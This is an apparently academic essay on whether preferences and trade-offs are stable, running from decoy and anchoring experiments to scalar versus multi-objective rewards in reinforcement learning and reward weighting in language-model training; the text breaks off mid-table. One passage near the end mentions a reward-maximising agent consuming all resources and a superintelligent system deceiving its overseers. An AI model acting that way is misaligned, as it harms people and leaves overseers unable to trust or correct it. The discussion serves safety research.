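Luce observed in 1977 that regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had yet contradicted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, contradicted it with 153 business students, who chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and televisions. Two numbers described each option. One beer, the target, cost $1.80 for six and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, which made it worse than the target but still cheaper than the competitor. Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time, but across the six products decoys raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points,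 an increase known as the attraction effect.

Those figures compare different groups of students. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. Their two answers differed in 109 of 541 cases, not counting the few in which they had chosen a decoy. In 69 of these they switched from the target to the competitor, and in 40 they switched the other way. So the net shift towards the target with the decoy present was only 29 cases, about 5% of the 541, and most of the switching looks like ordinary inconsistency. Huber and his co-authors suspect that students remembered their earlier answers, which would have hidden part of the effect.

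The decoy's effect depended on its position. Decoys that widened the range of the target's weaker dimension, as the beer rated 40 does, added about 13 points. Decoys that only filled a gap on the target's stronger dimension, such as a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50, added about 4. A decoy rated 30 worked no better than one rated 40, which counts against the explanation that a wider range of quality makes the 20 points between target and competitor look smaller. Hedgcock and Rao (2009) describe another explanation, that people give more weight to a dimension on which several options do well. Here that is price, since two of the three beers cost $1.80.

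Few products in shops come with a numerical rating for everything that matters about them. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with more natural options, such as drinks people tasted and hotel rooms they saw in photographs, and none showed an attraction effect. They then presented the same options in two ways, showing a gamble's chance of winning as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as either a rating or a photograph.

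| Target | Share without and with decoy, numbers | Share without and with decoy, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | 14%, 28% | 24%, 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | 21%, 37% | 34%, 35% |
| Television at $350 | 33%, 57% | 53%, 35% |

In a follow-up with about 4,000 web users, the decoy television again had its expected effect only when the televisions were described with numbers, but the apparent reversal with photographs did not recur.

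Pictures can produce the attraction effect if they show amounts. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed 1,500 people photographs of a large and a small bottle of olive oil, both full. Adding a large bottle that was only partly full raised the full large bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%. But with logos that differed in typeface, adding a badly spaced copy of one logo lowered the original's share from 55% to 46%. Brendl and his co-authors suggest that the full bottle looks larger next to the partly full one, whereas a flawed logo makes others in its style look worse.

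These purchases were imaginary. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British supermarket chain. They compared pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings. A wine sold one or two percentage points better against its rival when it beat the average of the other wines in the shop on both price and quality, but the difference nearly vanished among frequent buyers. The data don't record what was on the shelves, so Devine and colleagues inferred it from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day. Shops with different ranges of wine may also attract different customers. Even at face value, the result is far smaller than the shifts in the table above.

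### Choosing and matching

A larger instability appears when researchers ask for the same trade-off in two forms. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) described two road safety programmes for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. One would cut annual deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Choosing it implies valuing the 70 extra lives at $43 million or more, which is at least $614,000 each.

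Other people did a matching task, in which they saw the same table with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who fills in $30 million as the cost of the safer programme should reject it at $55 million. Only 4% gave answers that implied a preference for the safer programme at the original figures.

Tversky and his co-authors conclude that the more important dimension counts for more when people choose between options than when they match them, filling in a missing value to make the options equally attractive. They call this the prominence effect. "It saves more lives" is a good enough reason to choose a programme, but it doesn't help anyone fill in a missing cost. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that judgements of how strongly people prefer an option resemble choices, judgements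 of what it is worth in money resemble matching, and ratings fall in between.

This is a problem for anyone who measures weights. The trade-off procedure described earlier is a matching task, so it may give the most important dimension less weight than the same person's choices would. Neither weight is obviously correct. Matching makes people consider amounts, but they may just fill in a number that looks proportionate.

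### Arbitrary prices

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a random draw could make either answer binding. Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16.

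| Average offer | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

The offers roughly tripled, so the rate at which the students exchanged these products for money varied, but the relative values of similar products hardly changed. The rare wine was worth about 1.35 times as much as the average one to both groups, and the keyboard was worth 1.9 trackballs to one group and 2.1 to the other. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball.

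Students might have taken the number as a hint about the market price, even though they knew where it came from. A second experiment used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. All 132 participants heard the noise before they priced it. Some first considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine trials with real payments, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group asked for 60.

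Later attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. *Anchoring and cognitive ability* (Bergman, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2010) found the effect again for consumer goods, though it was weaker in people with higher test scores. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller difference that was not statistically significant. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) found that an obviously random price for a bottle of wine had no reliable effect in a large sample. Arbitrary numbers can probably shift what people say they would pay, but a threefold difference in a class of 55 is weak evidence of how large the shift usually is.

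### Focusing, relative thinking and salience

Economists have tried to turn such findings into formulas that predict which way a context will push a choice. Two of these models make the weight on a dimension depend on its range. Let vᵢ be the value of dimension i, on a scale that stays fixed when options come and go, and let Δᵢ be the difference between the highest and lowest vᵢ among the available options. The person chooses the option with the highest

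h(Δ₁)·v₁(x₁) + … + h(Δₙ)·vₙ(xₙ)

Someone with stable preferences has the same h whatever the range. This is compatible with the range rule for weights on scales from 0 to 1, because that rule covers cases where the analyst's scale changes, and the scale here is fixed.

In *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (2013), Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl assume that the weight h(Δ) on a dimension rises with Δ, the range of the options' values on that dimension, because people attend to dimensions on which their options differ a lot. In *A Model of Relative Thinking* (2021), Benjamin Bushong, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein instead assume that h falls with the range, because a given difference looks smaller when the range is wider. They also assume that h(Δ)·Δ rises with Δ, so a difference spanning the whole range still counts for more when the range is wider.

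A person who values a job at p + 0.3d, where p is pay in thousands of dollars and d is the number of free days, finds $12,000 with 20 free days as good as $15,000 with 10. The ranges of pay and free days are each worth 3 to her. A third job offers $10,000 and 20 free days. It pays less than the $12,000 job for the same leisure and widens the range of pay from 3 to 5. The table uses h(Δ) = Δ for focusing and h(Δ) = 1/(1 + Δ) for relative thinking.

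| Model | Weight on pay | Weight on days | $12,000 and 20 days | $15,000 and 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | 1 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Focusing | 5 | 3 | 78 | 84 |
| Relative thinking | 1/6 | 1/4 | 3.5 | 3.25 |

With focusing, the wider range makes pay matter more to her, so she takes the better-paid job. With relative thinking, the $3,000 difference in pay seems smaller to her against the new $5,000 range, so she takes the $12,000 job.

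Like the beer rated 40, the third job matches one option on that option's stronger dimension and is worse on its weaker one. Decoys of this kind added about 13 points in the 1982 experiment, so the attraction effect supports relative thinking. A defender of focusing can reply that people drop obviously bad options before they notice any range. The experiment in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* is less open to that reply because it varied the prices of high-quality and low-quality versions of the same products. People bought more after price increases that widened the range, which relative thinking predicts and focusing does not.

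The focusing model predicts choices better when a benefit comes all at once and its costs are spread out. Suppose a bonus is worth 9 and requires nine days of overtime, each with a cost of 1. If each date is a separate dimension, the person compares 9·h(9) with 9·h(1). Focusing predicts that the bonus will look larger than the work, and relative thinking predicts that it will look smaller. In *Concentration Bias in Intertemporal Choice* (2022), Dertwinkel-Kalt, Gerhardt and colleagues offered people a similar bargain, and participants agreed to about 22% more work than standard discounting models predicted. Perhaps a large item stands out among many small ones, while people who compare only price and quality notice both and judge differences by contrast. If so, neither model holds in general, and an analyst needs to know how many dimensions a person thinks they are comparing.

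Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer's *Salience and Consumer Choice* (2013) compares each option with the average instead. A dimension stands out for an option if the option is proportionally far from the average on it. One measure that they use is

|a − ā| / (a + ā)

where a is the option's level and ā is the average level. The buyer then multiplies the less salient dimension by some number δ below 1. For quality worth q dollars and price p, her value is in effect q − δp when quality is salient and δq − p when price is.

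Suppose she has to buy one of two wines, whose quality is worth $20 and $30 to her. They cost $10 and $20 in a shop, and $50 and $60 in a restaurant. In both places the better wine is worth $10 more and costs $10 more, so stable preferences would leave her indifferent. But in the shop, the prices differ from their average by a larger proportion than the qualities do, so price is salient. With δ at ½, the cheaper wine scores 0 and the more expensive one −5. In the restaurant, quality is salient, and the cheaper wine scores −5 and the more expensive one 0. If these wines are the only options, the ranges of price and quality are the same in both places, so focusing and relative thinking predict no change.

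A result in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) fits this pattern. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator, and 68% would when it cost $15, but only 29% when it cost $125. Relative thinking can also explain this if buying nothing counts as an option, because spending then ranges from zero to $15 or from zero to $125. In all three models the analyst decides which options count, so they are hard to refute with a single experiment.

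### Whether the brain computes a common value

If the brain assigned each option one number on a fixed scale, we might expect people's trade-offs to vary much less across contexts. In *The root of all value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argue that the brain uses a common scale. They draw on 13 brain-imaging studies, which together show the link between subjective value and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex described in the first section.

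A common scale need not be a fixed one. Neurons in sensory areas respond to a stimulus relative to whatever surrounds it, and Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Glimcher proposed in 2013 that neurons that encode value do the same. In a simple version of their model, called divisive normalisation, the signal for option i is

Vᵢ / (σ + V₁ + … + Vₙ)

where σ is a constant. Take two snacks with values of 10 and 9, and let σ be 10. If a third snack has a value of 1, the signals for the better two are 0.333 and 0.300. If its value is 8, they are 0.270 and 0.243. The gap falls from 0.033 to 0.027, so with a constant amount of noise in the signals the person should pick the worse of the two more often. Louie and his co-authors reported this pattern in monkeys and in people choosing snacks.

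Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce this distractor effect in a direct replication or in a second experiment that tracked eye movements. Instead, they found that valuable distractors attracted people's gaze. Webb, Glimcher and Louie reanalysed the new data and argued that they do show normalisation, but Gluth and colleagues disputed this conclusion.

Even if the model is right, it explains only part of the behaviour above. Dividing every option's total by the same number doesn't change which total is highest, so it can make choices noisier but can't make a decoy reverse the average ranking. Normalisation could cause that reversal only if it acted on each dimension separately, before the brain combines them, and its effect would then resemble relative thinking.

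Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) reject the common scale altogether in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They point out that neural activity can rise with value without encoding it, because valuable options also attract attention and prompt stronger responses. An animal can learn what to do without learning what anything is worth, if each reward strengthens the tendency to repeat the action before it. A researcher would still find neurons whose activity tracked value, because the strongest tendencies would favour the most rewarding options. This view also fits the monkey recordings by Perkins and Rich described in the first section better than a common scale does, since those neurons tracked one attribute at a time.

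The imaging evidence can't settle whether the brain values options on a common scale, since both sides expect the correlations that Levy and Glimcher found. The answer also has limited bearing on whether trade-offs are stable. Trade-offs could change even with a common scale, if the brain rescaled it for every menu. They could also stay constant without one, if the brain compared pay with pay and leisure with leisure, then weighed the differences at a fixed rate.

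### Constructed preferences, or stable ones read with error

Many psychologists conclude that people often have no settled trade-offs and construct them when asked. Tversky said that perhaps the main finding that calls for this view is that people's choices depend on how they are elicited. Ariely and his co-authors offer an explanation for why constructed preferences look orderly. Suppose someone would accept any price between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for the average bottle, then to be consistent she must value the rare one at more than $25. Her later choices will be consistent because she remembers the earlier one, and an economist will find a well-behaved demand curve even though the first price was arbitrary. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, they argue that people sometimes don't even know whether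 a familiar activity is pleasant. Students first asked about paying to hear a poetry reading went on to offer money for it, while students first asked about being paid to hear it demanded money.

On the rival view, people have stable preferences but imperfect access to them. Sensible inference from uncertain impressions can produce the attraction effect, though random error can't, as the argument about regularity showed. Paulo Natenzon's *Random Choice and Learning* (2019) models a person who doesn't know exactly how much she likes each option and finds similar options easier to compare. She soon sees that the target beats the decoy, which is evidence that the target is good, while the competitor remains hard to judge. Until she learns more, she leans towards the target. Her underlying utilities never change, and Natenzon shows how an analyst can recover them from choices that vary with the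 menu. *Learning What to Want* similarly explains the effect as the result of combining what a person has learned about her preferences in different contexts.

The two views make different predictions about experience. If people have stable preferences but misread them, practice should reduce their errors, and frequent wine buyers did show almost no attraction effect. But Devine and colleagues acknowledge that these buyers may be repeating their last purchase. Someone who constructed a preference years ago would do the same. In the noise experiment, the influence of the first price did not weaken as people heard the noise again, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they were learning what it was worth to them.

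Each view seems right about different trade-offs. Stable preferences easily explain why people who would pay anywhere from $16 to $56 for a keyboard still agreed that it was worth more than a trackball, and why almost nobody picked an option that was plainly worse than another on offer. Rates are unstable between things that people rarely exchange, such as lives and public money. The simplest way to describe those rates is as a range of acceptable ones, as described earlier for incomplete preferences. If a person accepts any rate between $200 and $400 for a free day, a decoy or an anchor may lead her to act on $250 at one time and $350 at another, and both choices fit her preferences. If the same decoy led her to give up a free day for $100, that choice would conflict with them.

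An analyst can check for this by showing the person both of her answers. Someone who put the safer road programme first but matched it at $30 million may see the conflict and decide that one answer was a mistake. If she sees no reason to give up either answer, more careful questioning will not uncover a single trade-off rate, and any weight the analyst assigns her will be partly the analyst's own choice.

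## Whether a scalar reward can express several objectives

In reinforcement learning, a designer tells an AI system what to achieve by giving it a reward, a number it receives after each action. A parcel-delivery robot, for example, observes the state of its surroundings at each step and acts according to a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. A policy's value is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, and training searches for a policy with a high value. A designer who cares about both speed and safety has to fit both into the single reward or use a different method.

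### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) makes a separate claim, that perception, language, social skill and other abilities associated with intelligence can all arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and stop other animals from stealing them. The paper also briefly states that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

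Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward may be enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but not for all. They point out that weighted combinations rule out some policies that an agent might want. They also argue that a system with separate rewards adapts faster when priorities change, because it can learn good policies for many priorities at once and switch between them, while a system that has only received the total has to learn again. They treat multiple objectives as the general case, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, whereas Silver and colleagues had called the single reward the general case and multiple objectives a special one.

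The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a squirrel could develop every ability that Silver and colleagues mention under a reward that represents nobody's goals well. Vamplew and colleagues also note that the brain's value signal for food is stronger when an animal is hungry, but a single utility function with diminishing returns would produce the same effect, so this doesn't count against a single scale. Their objection to weighted combinations is more serious, and mathematical work has since shown that all three of Silver and colleagues' examples hold only under certain conditions.

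### The axiom behind Markov rewards

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines what conditions a goal must meet for a scalar reward to express it. The paper treats a goal as preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, each history can be assigned a utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility when that step is added to the history. However, this reward may depend on the entire history, so the agent might need to remember all of it to calculate the reward.

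To obtain a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two ways in which events could continue, and let t be a single step that comes first. The axiom requires that putting t in front of both multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. For example, suppose γ(t) is 1 and a coin toss decides whether a robot has a good day or a bad day. If the designer can add a minute of charging at the start of one of those days, the designer must not care which one.

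Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and history h. The preferences determine the reward apart from its unit. They also determine the discount, which can differ from one step to the next, so a designer who picks a discount factor for convenience may be changing the goal.

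Some goals violate only the fifth axiom. Suppose the robot should turn one way in the first corridor and the other way in the second. The value of turning left in the second corridor then depends on the first turn, so no Markov reward can represent this goal unless the state includes the first turn.

Memory does not help with goals that violate the other four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit can violate independence. An example is requiring the robot to be as fast as possible while keeping its average safety score at 0 or higher.

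| Route | Speed | Safety | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast | 3 | −1 | No |
| Even chance of slow or very careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even chance of fast or very careful | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

The very careful route has a speed of 0 and a safety score of 1. The designer prefers the slow route to the fast one, but prefers the fast one when each has an even chance of being replaced by the very careful route. Limits on average risk are common, and a regulator who sets one is not obviously irrational. The theorem implies only that no single reward can express a goal with such a limit.

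### Why only weighted sums reduce to one reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, start from several Markov rewards and a rule that uses their values to rank policies. They ask when a single Markov reward, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, would rank every policy in the same order as the rule. They prove that if any such reward exists, some weighted sum of the original rewards also gives that ranking. The conclusion resembles Harsanyi's, but their theorem covers only the lotteries that policies can produce.

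Applying the theorem to four rules that are not weighted sums shows that a single reward can replace each of them only in degenerate cases.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first reward, with later rewards breaking ties | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
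| Maximin | By whichever reward has the lowest value | The same reward has the lowest value under every policy |
| Counting thresholds | By how many rewards reach their thresholds | Every policy reaches the same thresholds |
| Constraint | By the first reward until it reaches a threshold, then by the second | No policy exceeds the threshold, every policy reaches it, or both rewards rank policies identically |

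A simple case shows why a single reward cannot express these rules. Suppose a fast policy scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, and a careful policy scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. If the robot follows the fast policy with probability p and the careful one otherwise, it scores p for speed and 1 − p for safety on average. (A policy that randomises its actions step by step can achieve the same averages.) Any single reward gives this mixture a weighted average of the two policies' values, so as p increases, the mixture's value must rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same. Under maximin, the mixture improves until p is one half and then gets worse. Maximising safety while requiring a speed score of at least 0.5 also makes the even mixture best. If both objectives have a threshold of 0.4, the even mixture reaches both thresholds, while each pure policy reaches only one.

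The lexicographic rule fails for the reason given in the second section. If speed comes first, even the smallest gain in speed must outweigh every gain in safety, and no finite weight on speed can ensure that.

Skalse and Abate require the reward to match the objective's whole ordering of policies. Matching only the best policy would be trivial, because for any deterministic policy that doesn't change over time, some reward makes that policy the best. They reject this weaker standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Their reason is good, but the weaker standard is still useful for lexicographic goals. With finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on the first reward makes a lexicographically best policy score highest, much as 31x + y did for whole numbers, even though it ranks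 some of the other policies wrongly.

Skalse and Abate also find that a Markov reward generally can't represent aversion to risk. If risk aversion is expressed as a curved utility function of the total reward, the reward for each step must depend on the total so far. Silver and colleagues' claim about risk therefore holds only if the state includes the running total. Other tasks depend on what the robot could have done, such as "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards typically can't express these tasks either, and outline specialised algorithms that could learn them.

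### Policies that no weights select

A third, moderate policy is worth 0.4 on each objective. As an earlier section showed, it is Pareto-optimal among the three, but no weighted sum selects it. On a graph of speed against safety, it lies in a dent below the straight line between the fast and careful policies. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line outwards to the last available point it touches, and a point in a dent is never the last. Vamplew and colleagues describe this limitation when they say that no linear weighting favours solutions in concave regions of the frontier.

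If the robot can toss a coin to choose between the fast and careful policies, it averages 0.5 on both objectives, which beats the moderate policy on each. So a designer who cares only about averages loses nothing if the moderate policy never maximizes the weighted sum. But no choice of weights makes the coin toss the only optimum either. With equal weights, the fast policy, the careful policy and every mixture of the two score 0.5, so training could just as easily produce a robot that always uses the fast policy.

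Mixing policies is unacceptable when each run has to be good on both objectives. A robot that is reckless on half its trips may have a tolerable average, but its care on the other trips does not protect the people in its way on the reckless ones. Mixing is also unacceptable when there will be only one run, or when people need to predict what the system will do. The next table assumes that each policy gives the same result on every run.

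| Policy | Lower of the two averages | Average of the lower score on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between fast and careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two columns also differ in whether a single reward can represent them. The last column assigns a utility to each run and averages it, which is consistent with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The designer can keep running totals for speed and safety in the state and give the robot one reward at the end of each run, equal to the lower total. This reward is a scalar, though not a weighted sum of the original two. The robot gets no feedback until the run is over, which makes learning harder.

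The lowest average (middle column), by contrast, violates independence. The fast and careful policies tie at 0, but if each has an even chance of being replaced by the fast policy, the fast policy stays at 0 and the careful one rises to 0.5. No reward can reproduce that, however much the robot remembers. So the claim that a scalar cannot express maximin is true if maximin means maximizing the lowest average, but false if it refers to the lowest score on each run.

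### Objectives with different discount factors

Trade-offs over time, the remaining example from Silver and colleagues, are a problem for a scalar reward when the objectives have different discount factors, as they might when a household robot serves two people, one more patient than the other. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) illustrates the problem with an agent that either works or plays each day. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. A day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values each plan by adding the two discounted totals with equal weights.

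| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent still gives work and play equal weights tomorrow, it will make the same calculation and play again. It will do this every day and end up with the worst plan in the table.

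The agent has to change the weights to follow its original plan. On the first day, it multiplies the value of the second day's play by 0.5 and the value of the second day's work by 0.9, so these become the weights on the second day. Playing once more before starting work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3) = 2.68, while starting work immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work.

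In general, each objective's weight must be multiplied by its own discount factor at every step. If two objectives start with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the ratio of the first weight to the second grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, reaching 2.6 to 1 after ten steps and 117 to 1 after fifty.

Pitis proves that fixed weights can't avoid the problem. The proof keeps the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem and adds that every objective matters to the result and that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's own. The combined value is therefore a weighted sum with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. One step ahead, the two objectives count by w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. But for the agent to stay consistent, a single discount factor γ must apply to the whole sum, so

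w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

Since neither weight is zero, both objectives must have the discount factor γ. If their discount factors differ, the weights have to depend on history. They depend only on the number of steps taken if each discount factor is constant, but on past states and actions if the discount factors vary with them. In both cases, the designer can make the combined reward Markov again by adding one number per objective to the state.

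The growing ratio is a change of scale, in the first section's terms. Each objective's value is measured from the current day, and the changing weights convert it back to the first day's scale, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Fixed weights produce a change of preference, like that of the person who reverses her choice between £100 and £105 as the dates approach.

The drawback of consistency is that the more patient objective eventually determines almost every choice, and the agent must follow the first day's preferences on all later days. Pitis thinks this is a serious objection when the later days stand for later generations. A compromise that Pitis calls historical discounting moves the weights part of the way back to their starting values at each step. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. If it uses only its current weights each day, the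 result is worth 2.64 by the first day's standards. With slow historical discounting, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.11 out of a possible 3.20. The theorem doesn't settle how much influence earlier preferences should have, which is an ethical question.

### Non-linear rules as a safety measure

Vamplew and colleagues think that even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, using one would be dangerous. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for each round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people to help and perhaps build a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They recommend separate rewards for factors such as safety and ethics, so that people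 can inspect the trade-offs and adjust them after something goes wrong. The system could also defer to people when it faces an unfamiliar trade-off, such as between an animal's safety and production if a parrot escaped in an automated factory.

Keeping the rewards separate makes the trade-offs easier to see and correct, but having more rewards doesn't by itself make a system safe. A system with two rewards, one for collecting pebbles and one for saving electricity, still has no reason to avoid harming people. Vamplew and colleagues also acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive the people overseeing it.

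A better argument for a non-linear rule is that under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in performance makes up for any harm. Maximin prevents this, but it rejects even a tiny loss of safety in return for an enormous benefit. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, look for a middle course. They transform each objective's score before adding, so that losses count for more and more as they grow, while further gains count for less and less. One of their functions, with its scaling constant set to 1, is

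f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The next table applies it to three options, where 0 means no change.

| Option | Performance | Safety | Sum | Minimum | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | −0.1 | 99.9 | −0.1 | 4.5 |
| C | 200 | −3 | 197 | −3 | −13.8 |

The plain sum selects C, the minimum selects A, and soft maximin selects B.

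Smith and colleagues tested several such functions in small simulated worlds. In one, the agent carried bottles to a destination and received a penalty on a separate safety reward if it dropped and broke them. An agent using the function above learned faster in this world than one using an earlier method that gave safety priority up to a fixed threshold. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the designers of these worlds already knew what counted as harm and could measure it exactly.

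The choice of units can also change the outcome. Smith and colleagues introduce the method for values between which no precise conversion rate can be determined, but they leave the scaling factor for each objective at 1, which is itself a conversion rate. Near zero, the function trades one unit of performance for one unit of safety. If the designer measures safety in units a hundred times smaller, B's safety score becomes −10, its total falls below −22,000, and A wins. A non-linear rule can limit how much harm the system will accept for a gain in performance, but someone still has to set that limit.

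### Systems that recognise hard choices

Soft maximin ranks every pair of options, even when people have no settled ranking. Chang regards this as a basic mistake in the design of AI. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she criticises the assumption that one of two values must be better than the other or the two must be equal, which she says underlies ethics, law and economics. In *Human in the Loop!*, she proposes that machines recognise when options are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and then bring a person into the decision. She is developing this approach with a British government grant for AI safety research, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

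Chang wants machines to treat parity differently from uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness. She argues that the relation between options rules out tossing a coin when they are on a par, but not in the other three cases. A person can instead commit to one of the options, as the second section described, which she thinks no machine can do. People can also drift into an option without committing to it, which Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* illustrates with people who drift into relationships.

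Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees with Chang that current AI agents can't identify hard choices, but finds her case incomplete because it doesn't specify which type of AI she means or what goes wrong when a machine fails to recognise a hard choice. Wang attributes the difficulty to optimisation. Maximising a weighted sum presupposes a complete ranking of the options. Listing the Pareto-optimal options avoids that assumption, but the list doesn't distinguish hard choices from ties or even from easy choices. For example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on the list, since each is better in some respect. Wang treats language models separately because they can discuss several objectives and describe a choice as hard, which complicates the argument.

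Asking a person is also impractical in many settings. The planning software in a self-driving car chooses a path at every time step and can't refer each choice to a passenger. Instead, it usually minimises a weighted sum of penalties covering safety, comfort, progress and energy use, with weights that engineers tune until the car performs well in tests. Human judgement is more practical for choosing general rules. In a study of liver transplants that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, discarded those that were worse than another policy in every respect, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

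Wang explores an ensemble as a possible remedy. One version could use the set of utility functions from the second section. If a designer values preventing a scratch on a parcel at between one and three minutes of delay, the robot could evaluate each option with two rewards, one for each end of that range. If the two rewards rank the options differently, the robot asks the designer or follows a rule the designer chose in advance. If both rewards score the options equally, the options are tied.

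This would let the robot tell hard choices from ties, but it would not show why a choice is hard, because the two rewards disagree in the same way whether the options are on a par, incomparable or borderline cases of a vague word. That difference matters to Chang because it determines whether the robot may toss a coin, but it matters much less to a designer who only wants to know when to consult someone.

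Wang's second problem would remain even if a machine could identify every hard choice. When people face such a choice, they can often deliberate until they prefer one option, without learning new facts. Wang argues that a machine would have to modify its own objectives to do the same, and that whether to allow it that much autonomy is itself a difficult trade-off.

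## Prescribed, effective and revealed weights in language-model training

Developers usually train a language model to predict text first and then improve its answers with reinforcement learning, often using several rewards at once. One program checks whether an answer is correct, another whether it has the required format, and a third whether it stays within a length limit. A separate model, trained on people's judgements, may score safety. The developers multiply each reward by a prescribed weight and add the results. A reward's influence on training depends on both its weight and how much the reward varies between answers to the same prompt.

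### From prescribed to effective weights

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same safety score, the safety score doesn't affect that update, however large its weight.

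Suppose two rewards have prescribed weights of 1:1 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A typical difference in the first reward then changes the total four times as much as a typical difference in the second, so the effective weights are 4:1. The table shows this for four answers.

| First reward | Second reward | Advantage if the raw rewards are added | Advantage if each is first divided by its standard deviation |
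|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.73 | 0 |
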